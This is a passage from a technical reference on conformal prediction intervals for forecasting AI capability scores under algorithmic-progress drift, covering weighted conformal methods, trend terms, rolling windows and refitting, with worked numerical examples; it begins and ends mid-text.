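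They prove that the method has valid marginal coverage for any fitted scaling law "without distributional assumptions". The errors don't have to follow any particular distribution, but a split conformal proof still needs exchangeability, which here means that the law's relative errors must behave the same way for larger models as for the calibration models. Fitting a curve to small models can't ensure that. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, note that with no assumptions about a sequence, guaranteed coverage at each step would require infinitely wide intervals.

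A small error in the slope can make the assumption fail. Suppose a forecaster in the running example estimates k as 0.148 instead of 0.168 and calibrates on models of about the same size. The margin covers the error at that size. But for a model with 100 times as much compute, the forecast is another 0.09 units too low, and the coverage of a 90% limit falls to 75% (a calculation made for this reference).

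Joint coverage normally means that the intervals hold at several scales at once, but the theorem applies to one new model at a time. The 89.7% therefore comes from the simulated data and does not follow from the proof.

The simulation also can't test how a band handles drift. Synthetic scaling data without algorithmic change come from one fixed law, so b is the same for the first run and the last. On such data, a method that ignored release dates would do as well as one that used them. Testing a band against algorithmic progress requires models from different years, or at least a simulation in which the law changes.

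In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) choose more carefully which errors go into the calibration set. They sort training runs along the axis they want to extrapolate, such as compute. They fit their formula to the lowest 40%, predict all the runs above the cut and record the errors. Then they move the cut up by 5 percentage points and repeat, until it passes 85%. They pool the errors and use them to set the upper and lower margins of the band separately.

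Those errors all come from extrapolation, so they resemble the error in the next forecast much more closely than errors from a random split would. If the formula bends the wrong way at high compute, the calibration errors include some of that bias. Bryant and Liu tested the widely used Chinchilla formula on Farseer, a collection of about 400 language-model training runs. Its typical error in log loss was 0.009 for runs held out at random, but 0.022 for those with the most compute. A margin based on random holdouts would have been less than half the size needed. The formula did worse on the high-compute runs in eight of the nine datasets.

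The procedure doesn't give an exact guarantee, because it predicts the same runs repeatedly. With 100 runs it produces 375 errors, but these come from only 60 different runs (calculated for this reference), and the largest runs count most often. It also pools short extrapolations with long ones, so the margin may be too small for a forecast that extrapolates further than most of them did.

Bryant and Liu state that each fit holds only for a fixed architecture, data distribution and training recipe, which rules out drift. But a forecaster can apply the same idea over time by sorting past models by release date and predicting each one from what was known six months before it came out. In the running example, suppose that each compute-only forecast has the right value of b on the day it is made. Six months later, the average residual is 0.15 units for both the calibration models and the new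 model. The margin widens from 0.19 to 0.34 units, and coverage at that horizon returns to 90% (a calculation made for this reference). The forecast needs no trend term, but the rate of progress has to stay constant.

### Starting from a fitted capability boundary

A base forecast doesn't have to run through the middle of the data. Zhang and colleagues estimate capability boundaries with quantile regression, which fits a curve meant to lie above a chosen share of scores. In the standard method, a fit for the 98th percentile penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it.

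The fitted curve is only an estimate, so new models may exceed it more often than intended. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), Romano, Patterson and Candès tested quantile regression on eleven datasets from outside AI forecasting. Neural networks fitted this way covered 88.5% of new cases against a 90% target, and the paper cites other experiments in which coverage fell well below 50% against a 95% target.

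For an upper limit alone, their remedy amounts to split conformal prediction with the fitted boundary B(C) as the base forecast. The residuals are E = Y − B(C), and the margin moves the whole boundary up or down. Under exchangeability, the adjusted limit has the usual coverage guarantee. With 49 calibration models and a 98% target, the margin is the highest residual. If three of the models exceed the fitted boundary, by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 units, the boundary moves up by 0.09. If none exceeds it and the closest is 0.04 below, the boundary moves down by 0.04.

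This is more flexible than adding one margin to a central forecast, because the distance between the middle and the boundary can vary with compute. The band can be wider for small models if they differ more from one another than large ones. With neural networks, the two-sided bands of Romano and colleagues averaged 1.40 wide, compared with 2.16 for constant-width conformal bands. Calibrating each side separately, as a one-sided limit requires, increased the average to 1.58.

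The adjusted curve is still a limit for the next model, not a confidence limit for the boundary itself. It also has no special protection against drift, because the values of E rise when the true boundary rises. At ten releases a year, the 49 calibration models needed for a 98% limit take about five years to appear. Such a limit is therefore realistic for the large population of open-weight models but hardly for the frontier.

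Some forecasts produce their own intervals without a conformal step. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) models benchmark scores through four underlying abilities and derives 95% prediction intervals from the fitted model. Nearly all of these intervals contained the observed scores on two combined leaderboards. Their width came mainly from real variation between models rather than estimation error, so fitting the forecast to more models would barely narrow them. This is a reason to reserve a large share of the data for calibration when a conformal band is built on similarly plentiful data.

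### When the time trend changes

A trend term removes drift only while its rate is right. Suppose a forecaster in the running example has set g correctly at 0.297, and then the true rate doubles to 0.594 units a year. The forecast keeps rising at the old rate, so the residuals climb by 0.297 units a year, as fast as those of a compute-only forecast did before the change. The table gives the coverage of a 90% upper limit calibrated on the day of the change and not updated afterwards (calculated for this reference).

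| Time since the change | Old rate, no trend term | Old rate, trend term | Doubled rate, no trend term | Doubled rate, trend term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 90% | 61% | 78% |
| 6 months | 61% | 90% | 24% | 61% |
| 1 year | 24% | 90% | less than 1% | 24% |

The trend term still helps after the change, because the residuals would drift twice as fast without it. But they still drift, so a user who relies on the term to keep the band valid has the same problem as someone who ignored algorithmic progress all along.

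A change of this size happened in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of its capabilities index has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A date-only forecast that kept the slower rate would fall behind by 8 points a year, more than the trend it was meant to correct. Ho and colleagues, using their own scale, extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024, a date they chose as a worst case, and slightly underestimated the following year's progress. All the later record-setting models were reasoning models. A separate term for reasoning models would have fixed the forecast afterwards, but nobody could have estimated that term before such models existed.

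Refitting the trend helps, but slowly. Six months after the rate doubles, a straight line fitted to the last two years of models captures only 16% of the increase in slope. Its level also adjusts, and coverage for the next model is about 77%, compared with 61% if the forecaster keeps the old trend. A one-year window captures half of the increase, but it contains only ten models, so the standard error of the slope is 0.17 units a year, more than half the original trend. All these figures were calculated for this reference, and the coverage figures leave out estimation error.

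Another option is to leave the base forecast alone and predict its errors with a second model. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani call this scorecasting. They applied it, together with other corrections, to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official 80% intervals contained the actual number of deaths only 20% of the time, while the corrected ones did so 70% of the time. The second model could learn from forecast errors in other states, where deaths were rising at the same time. Frontier AI has no comparable parallel series, so a scorecaster would mostly have to extend the trend in past residuals. That is another time trend and fails in the same way. A scorecaster can also add noise. In *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025), one improved results for the weakest of three base forecasts but tended to worsen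 them for the better ones.

For an upper limit, it is safer to set the trend too high than too low. With g at 0.5 units a year, the top of the range that Ho and colleagues give, coverage in the running example stays at 90% or above for any steady rate up to 0.5. The drawback is that if the true rate is 0.297, the limit is 0.2 units too high after a year, as if the model had used more than three times its actual compute. If the rate doubled to 0.594, it would still exceed g, but coverage a year later would be 74%, compared with 24% if g were set at 0.297 (calculated for this reference).

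## Weighted conformal prediction

A trend term removes only the drift that the forecaster anticipated, and the rest stays in the residuals. Weighted conformal prediction instead adjusts the margin around the forecast by giving some past models more weight than others. The name covers two different methods. Covariate-shift weighting gives more weight to past models whose training compute is typical of new models. Fixed-weight conformal prediction, the method suited to drift, uses weights chosen in advance, with higher weights for recent models.

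### Weighting past models by their compute

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) covers data in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not. For a capability band, this would mean that new models tend to use more compute than past ones, but a given amount of compute still yields the same score.

Each past model gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

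w(C) = p_new(C) / p_past(C)

where p_new and p_past describe how common compute C is among new and past models. If models of some size are twice as common among new releases as in the calibration set, each past model of that size has a weight of 2. Dividing by the total turns the weights into shares:

share of past model i = w(Cᵢ) / (w(C₁) + … + w(Cₙ) + w(C))

The last term in the denominator is the weight of the new model, which has compute C. Its residual is unknown, so its share goes to the worst case, a residual of plus infinity. The margin is the first past residual, counting up from the lowest, at which the running total of shares reaches 1 − α. If the past shares total less than 1 − α, the margin is infinite. With equal weights, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction.

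If the ratios are correct, coverage is at least 1 − α. The proof replaces the step that needed exchangeability. Given all n + 1 models but not which one is new, each model's chance of being the new one is proportional to its w rather than equal, and the shares are exactly these chances.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, after resampling the test cases to shift their inputs. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average. Weighting by the true ratios raised this to 90.8%, and weighting by ratios estimated from the data gave 91.0%. Coverage varied more between splits than it does without a shift, because uneven weights make a calibration set behave like a smaller one, whose effective size is commonly calculated as (Σw)² / Σw².

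With few past models, weighting can make the band uninformative. In an example calculated for this reference, six of nine past models used about 10²⁴ FLOP and three used about 10²⁵, while new models are split evenly between the two levels. Each past model at 10²⁴ FLOP gets a weight of 0.75 and each at 10²⁵ gets 1.5, for a total of 9. A new model's 90% limit is finite only if its share of the total weight, including its own, is at most 10%. A new model at 10²⁴ FLOP has a share of 0.75/9.75, or 8%, so its limit is finite. A new model at 10²⁵ FLOP has a share of 1.5/10.5, or 14%, so its limit is infinite.

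### Two assumptions that capability data violate

Covariate-shift weighting assumes that the distribution of scores at fixed compute is the same for past and new models, but algorithmic progress changes that distribution. If developers kept using the same mix of compute while their methods improved, every ratio would equal 1 and the weighted band would be identical to the unweighted one. In the running example, its coverage would still fall from 90% to 61% in six months.

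If release date is added as a second input, scores at a given compute and date do not drift, because the date is fixed. But this violates the method's other assumption, that some past models have inputs like the new model's, because every new model comes out later than all the past ones.

The method assumes that new inputs stay within the range of past ones. A training run larger than any before it falls where p_past is zero, so the ratio has no finite value and past models can't be used to set the limit. The new model then receives all the weight, and the only safe limit is infinite.

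A classifier trained to tell past inputs from new ones can estimate the ratios used as weights, but *KMM-CP* (2026) shows that these estimates can grow without bound where past data are scarce and new data are common, even if the classifier's average error is small. When Tibshirani and colleagues used random forests for this, about 2% of cases produced an infinite weight until they restricted the classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps the weights as part of estimating them, because otherwise a few examples can largely determine the margin.

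Capping the weights makes the margin more stable but weakens the coverage guarantee. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restates a result that the loss of coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the weights, once they are scaled to average 1 over past models. Suppose that 1% of past models and 30% of new ones used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The correct weight for these large models is 30. Capping it at 10 could reduce coverage by up to 17.5 percentage points, so a nominal 90% limit guarantees only 72.5% coverage, assuming no drift (calculated for this reference).

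Covariate-shift weighting can help when a band calibrated mostly on small models is applied to a population with more large ones, if the forecast already accounts for algorithmic progress and the calibration set includes enough large models.

### Giving older models less weight

Barber and colleagues make no assumption about how the distribution changes. The forecaster chooses the weights before seeing the data, rather than calculating them from the inputs. Each past model gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 according to how closely it is likely to resemble the new model, which has a weight of 1. A common choice is a geometric discount, where the latest past model has weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, for some ρ below 1.

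The shares are

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

and the margin is again the weighted quantile of the past residuals, with the new model's share, 1/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1), at plus infinity.

Take the nine invented residuals from earlier, in order of release:

−2, +3, −7, +1, +6, −5, 0, +4, −3

With a discount of 0.9, the newest past model (residual −3) has a weight of 0.9 and the oldest (−2) has a weight of 0.39. The nine past weights add up to 5.51. The model being predicted has a weight of 1, so its share of the total is 1/6.51, or 15%. For an 80% target, the past residuals must make up at least 80% of the total weight. All nine make up 85%, but without the highest, +6, they make up only 76%. The margin is therefore +6, compared with +4 when all models count equally. For a 90% target, the margin is infinite because even all nine residuals make up less than 90%.

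The weighted quantile in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) omits the share of weight at infinity and divides the past weights by their own sum. This gives a finite limit however steep the discount, but the limit is too low. With a discount of 0.5 and unlimited history, the three latest models hold 87.5% of the weight, and a 90% limit computed this way covers only 76% of new models even without drift (a calculation made for this reference).

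### The smallest usable discount

A limit with target 1 − α is finite only if the new model's share is no more than α. That requires

w₁ + … + wₙ ≥ 1/α − 1.

A finite 90% limit requires the past models' weights to total at least nine times the new model's weight, which means at least nine past models if all the weights are equal.

The weights in a geometric discount add up to at most ρ/(1 − ρ), however long the history. A finite limit needs a total weight of at least 1/α − 1, so the discount per release, ρ, must be at least 1 − α. This is 0.9 for a 90% limit, 0.95 for a 95% limit and 0.98 for a 98% limit. With a smaller ρ, no amount of past data makes the limit finite. A 90% limit needs an unlimited history if ρ is exactly 0.9, but only 13 models if ρ is 0.95.

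These discounts are slow for a field that releases ten comparable models a year. At 0.9, a model's weight takes nearly eight months to halve, and the expected score in the running example rises by 1.3 standard deviations in that time. At 0.98, halving takes more than three years.

### What the fixed weights guarantee

Write R for the list of all n + 1 residuals, including the new model's, and Rⁱ for the same list after past model i and the new model have swapped places. The result of Barber and colleagues is

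coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ)

where d is the total variation distance and the sum runs over all past models.

The total variation distance d between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event (*Strategic Conformal Prediction*, 2024). It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when a single draw is enough to tell them apart. If a draw is equally likely to come from either distribution, someone who sees it can name the right one with a probability of at most (1 + d)/2.

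The two distributions in the guarantee describe whole lists of residuals. With exchangeable data, every distance is 0, so coverage is at least 1 − α for any fixed weights. By contrast, covariate-shift weighting with wrong ratios can lose coverage even if nothing has changed. Under drift, a swap puts an old residual where a new one belongs, and the distance measures how detectable the swap is. A past model weakens the guarantee only slightly if its weight is small or its residual has almost the same distribution as the new one.

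The proof has four steps.

1. Call a residual strange if it is higher than the weighted (1 − α) quantile of all n + 1 residuals. By the definition of a quantile, the strange residuals in any list have a total share of at most α.
2. Pick one position at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, and swap the new model into it. (If the draw picks the new model's own position, nothing moves.) Whenever the new model exceeds its limit, its residual is strange in the swapped list as well. This relies on the share at infinity and on the new model having at least as much weight as any other.
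3. If swaps made no difference to the distribution, the probability of finding a strange residual at the chosen position would equal the average total share of strange residuals, which is at most α.
4. In reality, swapping in position i can raise the probability of any event by at most d(R, Rⁱ). Position i comes up with probability w̃ᵢ, so the total increase is at most Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ).

The forecaster never has to carry out the random swap for a split conformal band. It serves only to prove the result.

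### The running example: 33% guaranteed, 72% achieved

The running example has a fixed drift and normal residuals, so both the guarantee and the true coverage can be calculated. All figures here were calculated for this reference, assuming a base forecast that uses compute alone, a discount of 0.9 and an unlimited history.

The expected residual rises by 0.0297 units per release, or 0.198 standard deviations. If residuals are independent and normal, swapping the new model with one from j releases earlier gives a distance of 2Φ(0.14j) − 1, where 0.14 is 0.198/√2. The distance is 0.11 for the most recent past model, 0.52 for one from half a year earlier and 0.84 for one from a year earlier. The total losses are in the next table.

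| Past models | Share of the weight | Average distance | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 releases ago | 37% | 0.30 | 11 |
| 6–10 releases ago | 22% | 0.72 | 16 |
| 11–20 releases ago | 20% | 0.95 | 19 |
| More than 20 releases ago | 11% | 1.00 | 11 |

The total loss is 57 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee from 90% to 33%. More than half of the loss comes from models over a year old. Barber and colleagues also bound the swap distance for any independent data. Using that bound instead of the exact normal formula gives a guarantee of 28%.

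For the true coverage, note that at a discount of 0.9 the past models hold exactly 90% of the weight. The limit therefore has to include all of them, which makes the margin the highest past residual. A new model exceeds the limit only if it beats the residual of every earlier model. If its own residual is z standard deviations above its expected value, the model from j releases ago falls below it with probability Φ(z + 0.198j). The chance of beating them all is the product

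Φ(z + 0.198) × Φ(z + 0.396) × Φ(z + 0.594) × …

averaged over the normal distribution of z. Numerical integration gives 27.7%, so coverage is about 72%.

The guarantee is so much lower because total variation allows for the worst event that could separate two lists, and the event that matters here is much milder. A two-year-old model is almost perfectly distinguishable from a new one, so the bound subtracts its entire weight from the guarantee, even though the only effect of its low residual is that it doesn't raise the margin. The bound also ignores the direction of drift. If scores at fixed compute fell at the same rate, the guarantee would still be 33%, although the limit would cover nearly every new model.

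At the smallest usable discount the margin is always the highest past residual, whatever the target. Asking for more coverage then changes the guarantee but not the limit:

| Target | Smallest discount | Guaranteed coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 45% | 72% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 33% | 72% |
| 98% | 0.98 | 9% | 72% |

The higher target has the weaker guarantee because it forces the forecaster to keep more weight on old models.

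A slower discount gives worse results when the history is long. With a discount of 0.95 and only 13 past models, the margin is again the highest residual, coverage is 72% and the guarantee is 39%. With unlimited history at the same discount, older models keep enough weight that the margin often falls below the highest residual, and coverage drops to 53% and the guarantee to 16%. This harm from old data is a reason to use the rolling window, which weights recent models equally and excludes older ones.

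Weighting does much better after a trend term has removed most of the drift. It can correct for a small error in the trend, but it is a poor substitute for the trend term. Suppose the forecaster underestimates the yearly rise by 0.06 units, the standard error found earlier for a trend fitted to 20 models. At a discount of 0.9 with unlimited history, the guarantee is 71% and coverage is 92%.

### Where fixed weights have worked

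Barber and colleagues report much better results on their test data. In a simulation of 2,000 points where the underlying relation changed abruptly twice, an unweighted 90% band covered 83.5% of new points and a weighted band covered 88.4%. On 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%.

Both tests used a discount of 0.99 per observation. The weights then add up to as much as 99, well above the total of about nine needed for a finite 90% limit, and their half-life of 69 observations is short compared with the length of the data. For frontier models at ten releases a year, 69 observations would take seven years. Whether weighting works depends on how far the distribution moves in the time it takes to accumulate a total weight of about nine. In the electricity data it hardly moves, but in the running example it moves by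 more than a standard deviation.

In their third, harder test, they calibrated on US counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted how the Democratic vote had changed in the rest of the country in 2020, giving more weight to counties that had similar populations in 2016. Weighting raised coverage from 74.3% to 82.0%, still well below the 90% target. Eastern counties that resembled the others in the recorded data evidently still differed from them in unrecorded ways.

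### Why release data cannot supply the distances

The 33% figure was available only because the running example specifies the drift and the scatter. With real releases, nobody knows the distances. Each distance is between residual distributions, and each model provides only one draw from its own distribution. The new model provides none until someone tests it. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) points out that the gap cannot be calculated in advance for this reason. One could estimate the gap from inputs alone, but only by assuming that the relation between input and outcome has not shifted, which for a capability band would mean assuming there has been no algorithmic progress.

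Past residuals help only if the future resembles the past in some stated way. Twenty releases with perfectly level residuals are as compatible with a distance near 0 for the next model as with a distance near 1, if that model is the first of a new kind, as the first reasoning models were. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, neither their bound nor any other method can guarantee coverage for a new distribution that does not resemble the old ones.

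They work out two such assumptions. The first is gradual drift, where the distance between the distributions of single residuals grows by at most ε per release. For independent data, the coverage gap is then at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). In the running example, ε is 0.079, so a discount of ρ = 0.9 gives an uninformative bound of 158 percentage points. At that discount, the bound would fall to 5 points only if drift were about a thirtieth of the central estimate (both figures calculated for this reference).

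The other assumption is that the distribution jumps suddenly and then stays stable. If the last k models all come from the same distribution as the new one, the gap is at most ρᵏ, however different the earlier models were. At a discount of 0.9, it takes 22 releases, or more than two years, to push this bound below 10 points. Actual coverage is again much better than the bound implies. With unlimited history, the margin is the highest past residual, so it is at least as high as all k residuals since the jump. By the ranking argument for exchangeable models, coverage is therefore at least k/(k + 1), which is 83% after five releases (a calculation made for this reference).

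Barber and colleagues argue that a forecaster needs only qualitative knowledge to choose sensible weights, such as knowing that drift is gradual and so recent data deserve more weight. They are right about choosing weights, but stating a guaranteed coverage level requires a numerical estimate of drift. In the running example, guaranteed coverage falls from 61% to 21% as drift rises from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, the range Ho and colleagues consider plausible (calculated for this reference).

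Someone who knew the drift well enough to narrow that range could do better by including the drift in the base forecast. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that coverage in conformal prediction can come from exchangeability or, when exchangeability fails, from a sufficiently accurate model of the data. The fixed-weight bound describes the case in between, where the data are close to exchangeable but nobody has modelled the difference, and frontier releases are further from exchangeable than that.

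### Choosing the weights from data

The guarantee applies to weights fixed in advance. If a forecaster tries several discounts on past releases and keeps the one that gives the lowest limit, the same residuals are used to choose the discount and to set the limit, and the bound no longer holds as stated. Barber and colleagues sketch an extension to weights that depend on the data, in which each distance is conditional on the weights, but they leave the details to later work. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address this problem.

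*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) learns the weights from a few unlabelled samples (inputs without outcomes) from the new distribution. For capability bands, these could be the compute figures of untested models. They would show a shift towards larger training runs but not an improvement in algorithms, because a model's compute figure doesn't reflect how well its developer used that compute.

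Another approach gives more weight to past cases that resemble the present one. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) does this with features of the prompts that users send to a language model. If the weights depend only on those features, and outcomes are independent once the features are known, the bound of Barber and colleagues holds conditionally on the features. The paper also explains that concentrating weight on the most similar cases makes the distances in the bound smaller but reduces the effective sample size. The sampling error of the margin grows in proportion to one over the square root of that sample size. With ten models a year, a forecaster can concentrate the weight very little before this error becomes too large.

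Similarity weights suit data in which old conditions return. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* gives the example of a heatwave that has more in common with one two years ago than with the weather two days ago. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) likewise applies the bound to a model with recurring regimes. With algorithmic progress, old conditions rarely return, because developers seldom go back to the methods of two years ago. Model type may be an exception. A forecaster could decide in advance to give past reasoning models more weight when the next model is also a reasoning model. This would help with the jump between non-reasoning and reasoning models, but not with progress within either group.

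Even where conditions recur, the benefit is in doubt. In *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) retested their own method, which weights past residuals by how closely the data's frequency pattern at the time matches the recent one. Their earlier preprint had reported intervals 28% narrower on electricity demand and 42% narrower on temperature than adaptive conformal inference, a method that adjusts the target after each success or failure. The gains came from centring the intervals on different forecasts, the previous hour's value for their method and the value 24 hours earlier for adaptive conformal inference. When both used the same forecast, the difference in width was 0.0% for electricity and 0.9% for temperature.

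On those two series, the best-performing similarity weights were nearly uniform. Opoku and Banahene also report that their companion study found no benefit from similarity weights over weights that favour recent data on any of its nine real series. Their correction matters when comparing capability bands, because a better base forecast can easily be mistaken for a better weighting scheme.

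## Rolling windows and change detection

A geometric discount gives a finite 90% limit only if it keeps some weight on models that are years old. A rolling window avoids this by giving the last n models equal weight and dropping all older ones. After each release, the forecaster does the following:

1. Compute the new model's residual from the base forecast.
2. Add it to the calibration set.
3. Remove the oldest residual.
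4. Recompute the margin by the usual ranking rule.

With a rolling window, the limit rises immediately after a miss but comes down slowly. In the earlier example with nine invented residuals, the oldest is −2 and the 90% margin is +6. Suppose the next model beats its forecast by 8 points, exceeding the limit. The −2 drops out of the window and the margin rises to +8. It stays at +8 or higher for nine releases, most of a year, even if that one result was a fluke.

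A rolling window is a special case of fixed weights, so the coverage bound of Barber and colleagues applies. For a nine-model window in the running example, the bound guarantees at least 46% coverage (calculated for this reference).

### How long the window should be

Nine models is the shortest window with a finite 90% limit, and the margin is then the highest of the nine residuals. In the running example, as with the geometric discount of 0.9, a new model exceeds the limit only if it beats every past model that counts. With nine of them,

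miss rate = ∫ φ(z) · Φ(z + 0.198) · Φ(z + 0.396) · … · Φ(z + 1.782) dz

where z is the new model's own residual, in standard deviations above its expected value, 0.198 is the drift per release and φ is the standard normal density. The integral runs over all z. Numerical integration gives 0.281, so the limit covers about 72% of new models. Without drift, the integral would be exactly 1/10.

With a rolling window, coverage stays at 72% while drift is steady, because every new model is equally far ahead of the nine before it. If nobody updates the limit, its coverage falls to 24% in a year. The window stops the loss from growing but doesn't recover the coverage already lost. The window's coverage falls from 84% to 61% (calculated for this reference) as drift rises from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, the range that Ho and colleagues consider plausible.

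Longer windows give the following results for a 90% target, again calculated for this reference.

| Models in the window | Years of releases | Residual that sets the limit | Coverage without drift | Coverage with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | Highest | 90% | 72% |
| 18 | 1.8 | Highest | 95% | 72% |
| 19 | 1.9 | Second-highest | 90% | 53% |
| 29 | 2.9 | Third-highest | 90% | 40% |

Widening the window from 9 to 18 models hardly changes coverage, because the limit is still the highest residual and the added models are so old that they rarely have it. Adding a 19th model moves the limit to the second-highest residual, and coverage drops by 19 percentage points. With real data, where nobody knows the drift, a forecaster could easily choose 20 models as a round number and lose much of the benefit of a rolling window.

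A shorter window requires a lower coverage target. An 80% limit needs only four models, and in the running example it covers 68% of new models. The shortfall is smaller than at 90%, but the limit is much noisier. Even without drift, a limit set by the highest of four residuals has a 6% chance of covering fewer than half of future models.

These figures assume that the forecaster sets each limit just before the release, when every earlier score is known. A provider planning a model has to set the limit sooner. If the forecaster sets the nine-model limit five releases (half a year) earlier, it covers 40% of new models. If the forecast includes a trend term that is too slow by only 0.06 units a year, the limit from the same window covers about 87% (all figures calculated for this reference).

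### Rolling the margin without refitting the forecast

Rolling the calibration set and refitting the base forecast are separate decisions. EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), which Xu and Xie (2020) introduced in *Conformal prediction for time series*, is the best-known method that rolls the calibration set without refitting the forecasts. It typically draws 20 to 50 random resamples of the training data and fits one forecast to each. It computes each training point's residual from the average of the forecasts that were not fitted to that point, so every point can serve for both fitting and calibration. As new outcomes arrive, EnbPI replaces the oldest residuals with the newest.

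Its guarantee replaces exchangeability with two other assumptions. One is that the errors in the window and the next error are independent and follow the same distribution. A weaker version allows dependence that fades with time, as long as the distribution stays the same. The other assumption is that the fitted forecast is close to the true relation, with an error of at most δ at the new point and a root-mean-square error of at most δ over the window. With T residuals, coverage then differs from the target by at most

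12 √(ln(16T) / T) + 4(L + 1)(δ^(2/3) + δ)

where L limits how steep the cumulative distribution of the errors can be. Both parts shrink to zero with enough data and an ever better forecast. But the first part alone doesn't fall below 100 percentage points until T reaches about 1,450 (calculated for this reference), so the bound says nothing about a window of nine. Xu and Xie call it a worst-case analysis, and in their simulations coverage stayed near the 95% target even with small training sets. Another finite-sample result, a floor of 1 − 2α, requires exchangeable data and applies only with the sliding switched off. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the exchange accurately: EnbPI gives up a guarantee for finite samples in order to handle dependent data.

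Algorithmic progress violates the assumptions whether or not the forecast uses release date as an input. If the forecast uses compute alone, the drift goes into the errors, which then no longer share a distribution. If it also uses release date, the errors can be stable, but the forecast has to be accurate at a date later than any in its training data. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) notes that a forecast trained only once will eventually stop describing a series whose dynamics change. EnbPI also pools all residuals in the window. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* calls this a major limitation when the spread of the errors varies, and recommends a successor method that estimates the margin conditionally.

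Xu and Xie avoid refitting because it takes a lot of computation for large neural networks. A scaling curve with two or three parameters takes almost no time to refit, so their reason doesn't apply to capability bands.

### Refitting, and what to do with the old residuals

After refitting, the forecaster can keep the old residuals or recompute them from the new forecast, and the choice matters a great deal under drift.

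Suppose the forecaster in the running example sets the level b before each release to its average over the last nine models. Those models are, on average, five releases older than the one being forecast, so each new model beats its forecast by about 0.15 units. If the forecaster keeps each residual as calculated on release day, the margin accounts for this constant lag, as it did for the forecasts made six months ahead. Coverage is close to, but not exactly, 90%, because successive forecasts share models and their errors are slightly correlated. The method needs 18 models, nine for the earliest forecast and nine for the residuals.

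Now suppose the forecaster recomputes all nine residuals from the latest forecast. If the refit raises b by c, every residual falls by c, and so does the margin. The limit is the forecast plus the margin, so it does not change. Coverage is again 72%, the same as without a refit (both cases calculated for this reference).

Recomputing helps when a refit changes the shape of the forecast. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) update a regression after each observation and recompute the residual for every point in the window, using a fit that leaves out that point. Refitting separately for each point would take far too long, so they use a type of regression whose leave-one-out residuals can be calculated with a formula. They combine this method with feedback on the miss rate, which the next section covers.

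In each of their two simulations, the relation between inputs and outcome changes once, after 250 of 1,000 observations. The window holds 250 observations and the target is 90%. These are the results with the simplest form of feedback, averaged over 50 runs.

| Simulation | Old residuals | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relation | Kept | 95.5% | 4.13 |
| Linear relation | Recomputed | 90.5% | 2.89 |
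| Curved relation | Kept | 93.7% | 2.63 |
| Curved relation | Recomputed | 90.3% | 2.13 |

Both rows of each pair use the same type of regression, so the comparison isolates the effect of recomputing the residuals. Recomputing narrows the bands by 30% in one pair and 19% in the other. The method that keeps its old residuals covers too much because large errors from just after the change stay in its calibration set long after the regression has adapted.

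This is good evidence for recovery after an abrupt change, but the simulations provide 750 stable observations after the change for refitting the regression. Jun and Ohn also tested real series, including electricity prices and a stock price around the 2008 financial crisis, and local coverage again stayed nearly constant. They prove only that the long-run share of misses approaches the target, and they report that performance depends strongly on the window length. A capability forecaster would have to estimate a new trend, g, from very few models. With nine models released over 0.9 years, the standard error of g is 0.19 units a year, about two-thirds of the true rate in the running example (calculated for this reference).

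*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) addresses repeated refitting rather than drift, and despite its title, its method keeps all old data. The method scores each new observation with the current forecast, then trains on it. It decides whether a candidate value belongs in the band by comparing it with each past observation, using the forecast that was current when that observation arrived. For exchangeable data, coverage is at least 1 − 2α however the forecast changes, so a nominal 90% band is guaranteed at least 80% coverage. Cheng and colleagues prove that this factor of two is unavoidable without further assumptions, though coverage returns to about 1 − α if the forecast stabilizes.

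Drift appears only in an appendix, which lowers the guarantee by twice the average total variation distance between the past observations and the new one. In the running example, if the mix of compute stays the same, the guarantee is 6% after nine releases and zero after eleven (calculated for this reference).

### Windows that reset when something changes

A fixed window length is a compromise between stable periods, when old residuals are still useful, and periods of change, when they are misleading. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) presents an algorithm, DriftOCP, that sets the length from the data. It keeps one margin for a whole round of observations and then recomputes the margin from that round. The rounds last 3, 9, 27, 81 observations and so on. If DriftOCP detects drift, it ends the round and starts again with a round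 of three.

The detection step runs after every observation. For each possible starting point in the current round, it takes the L observations since then and computes

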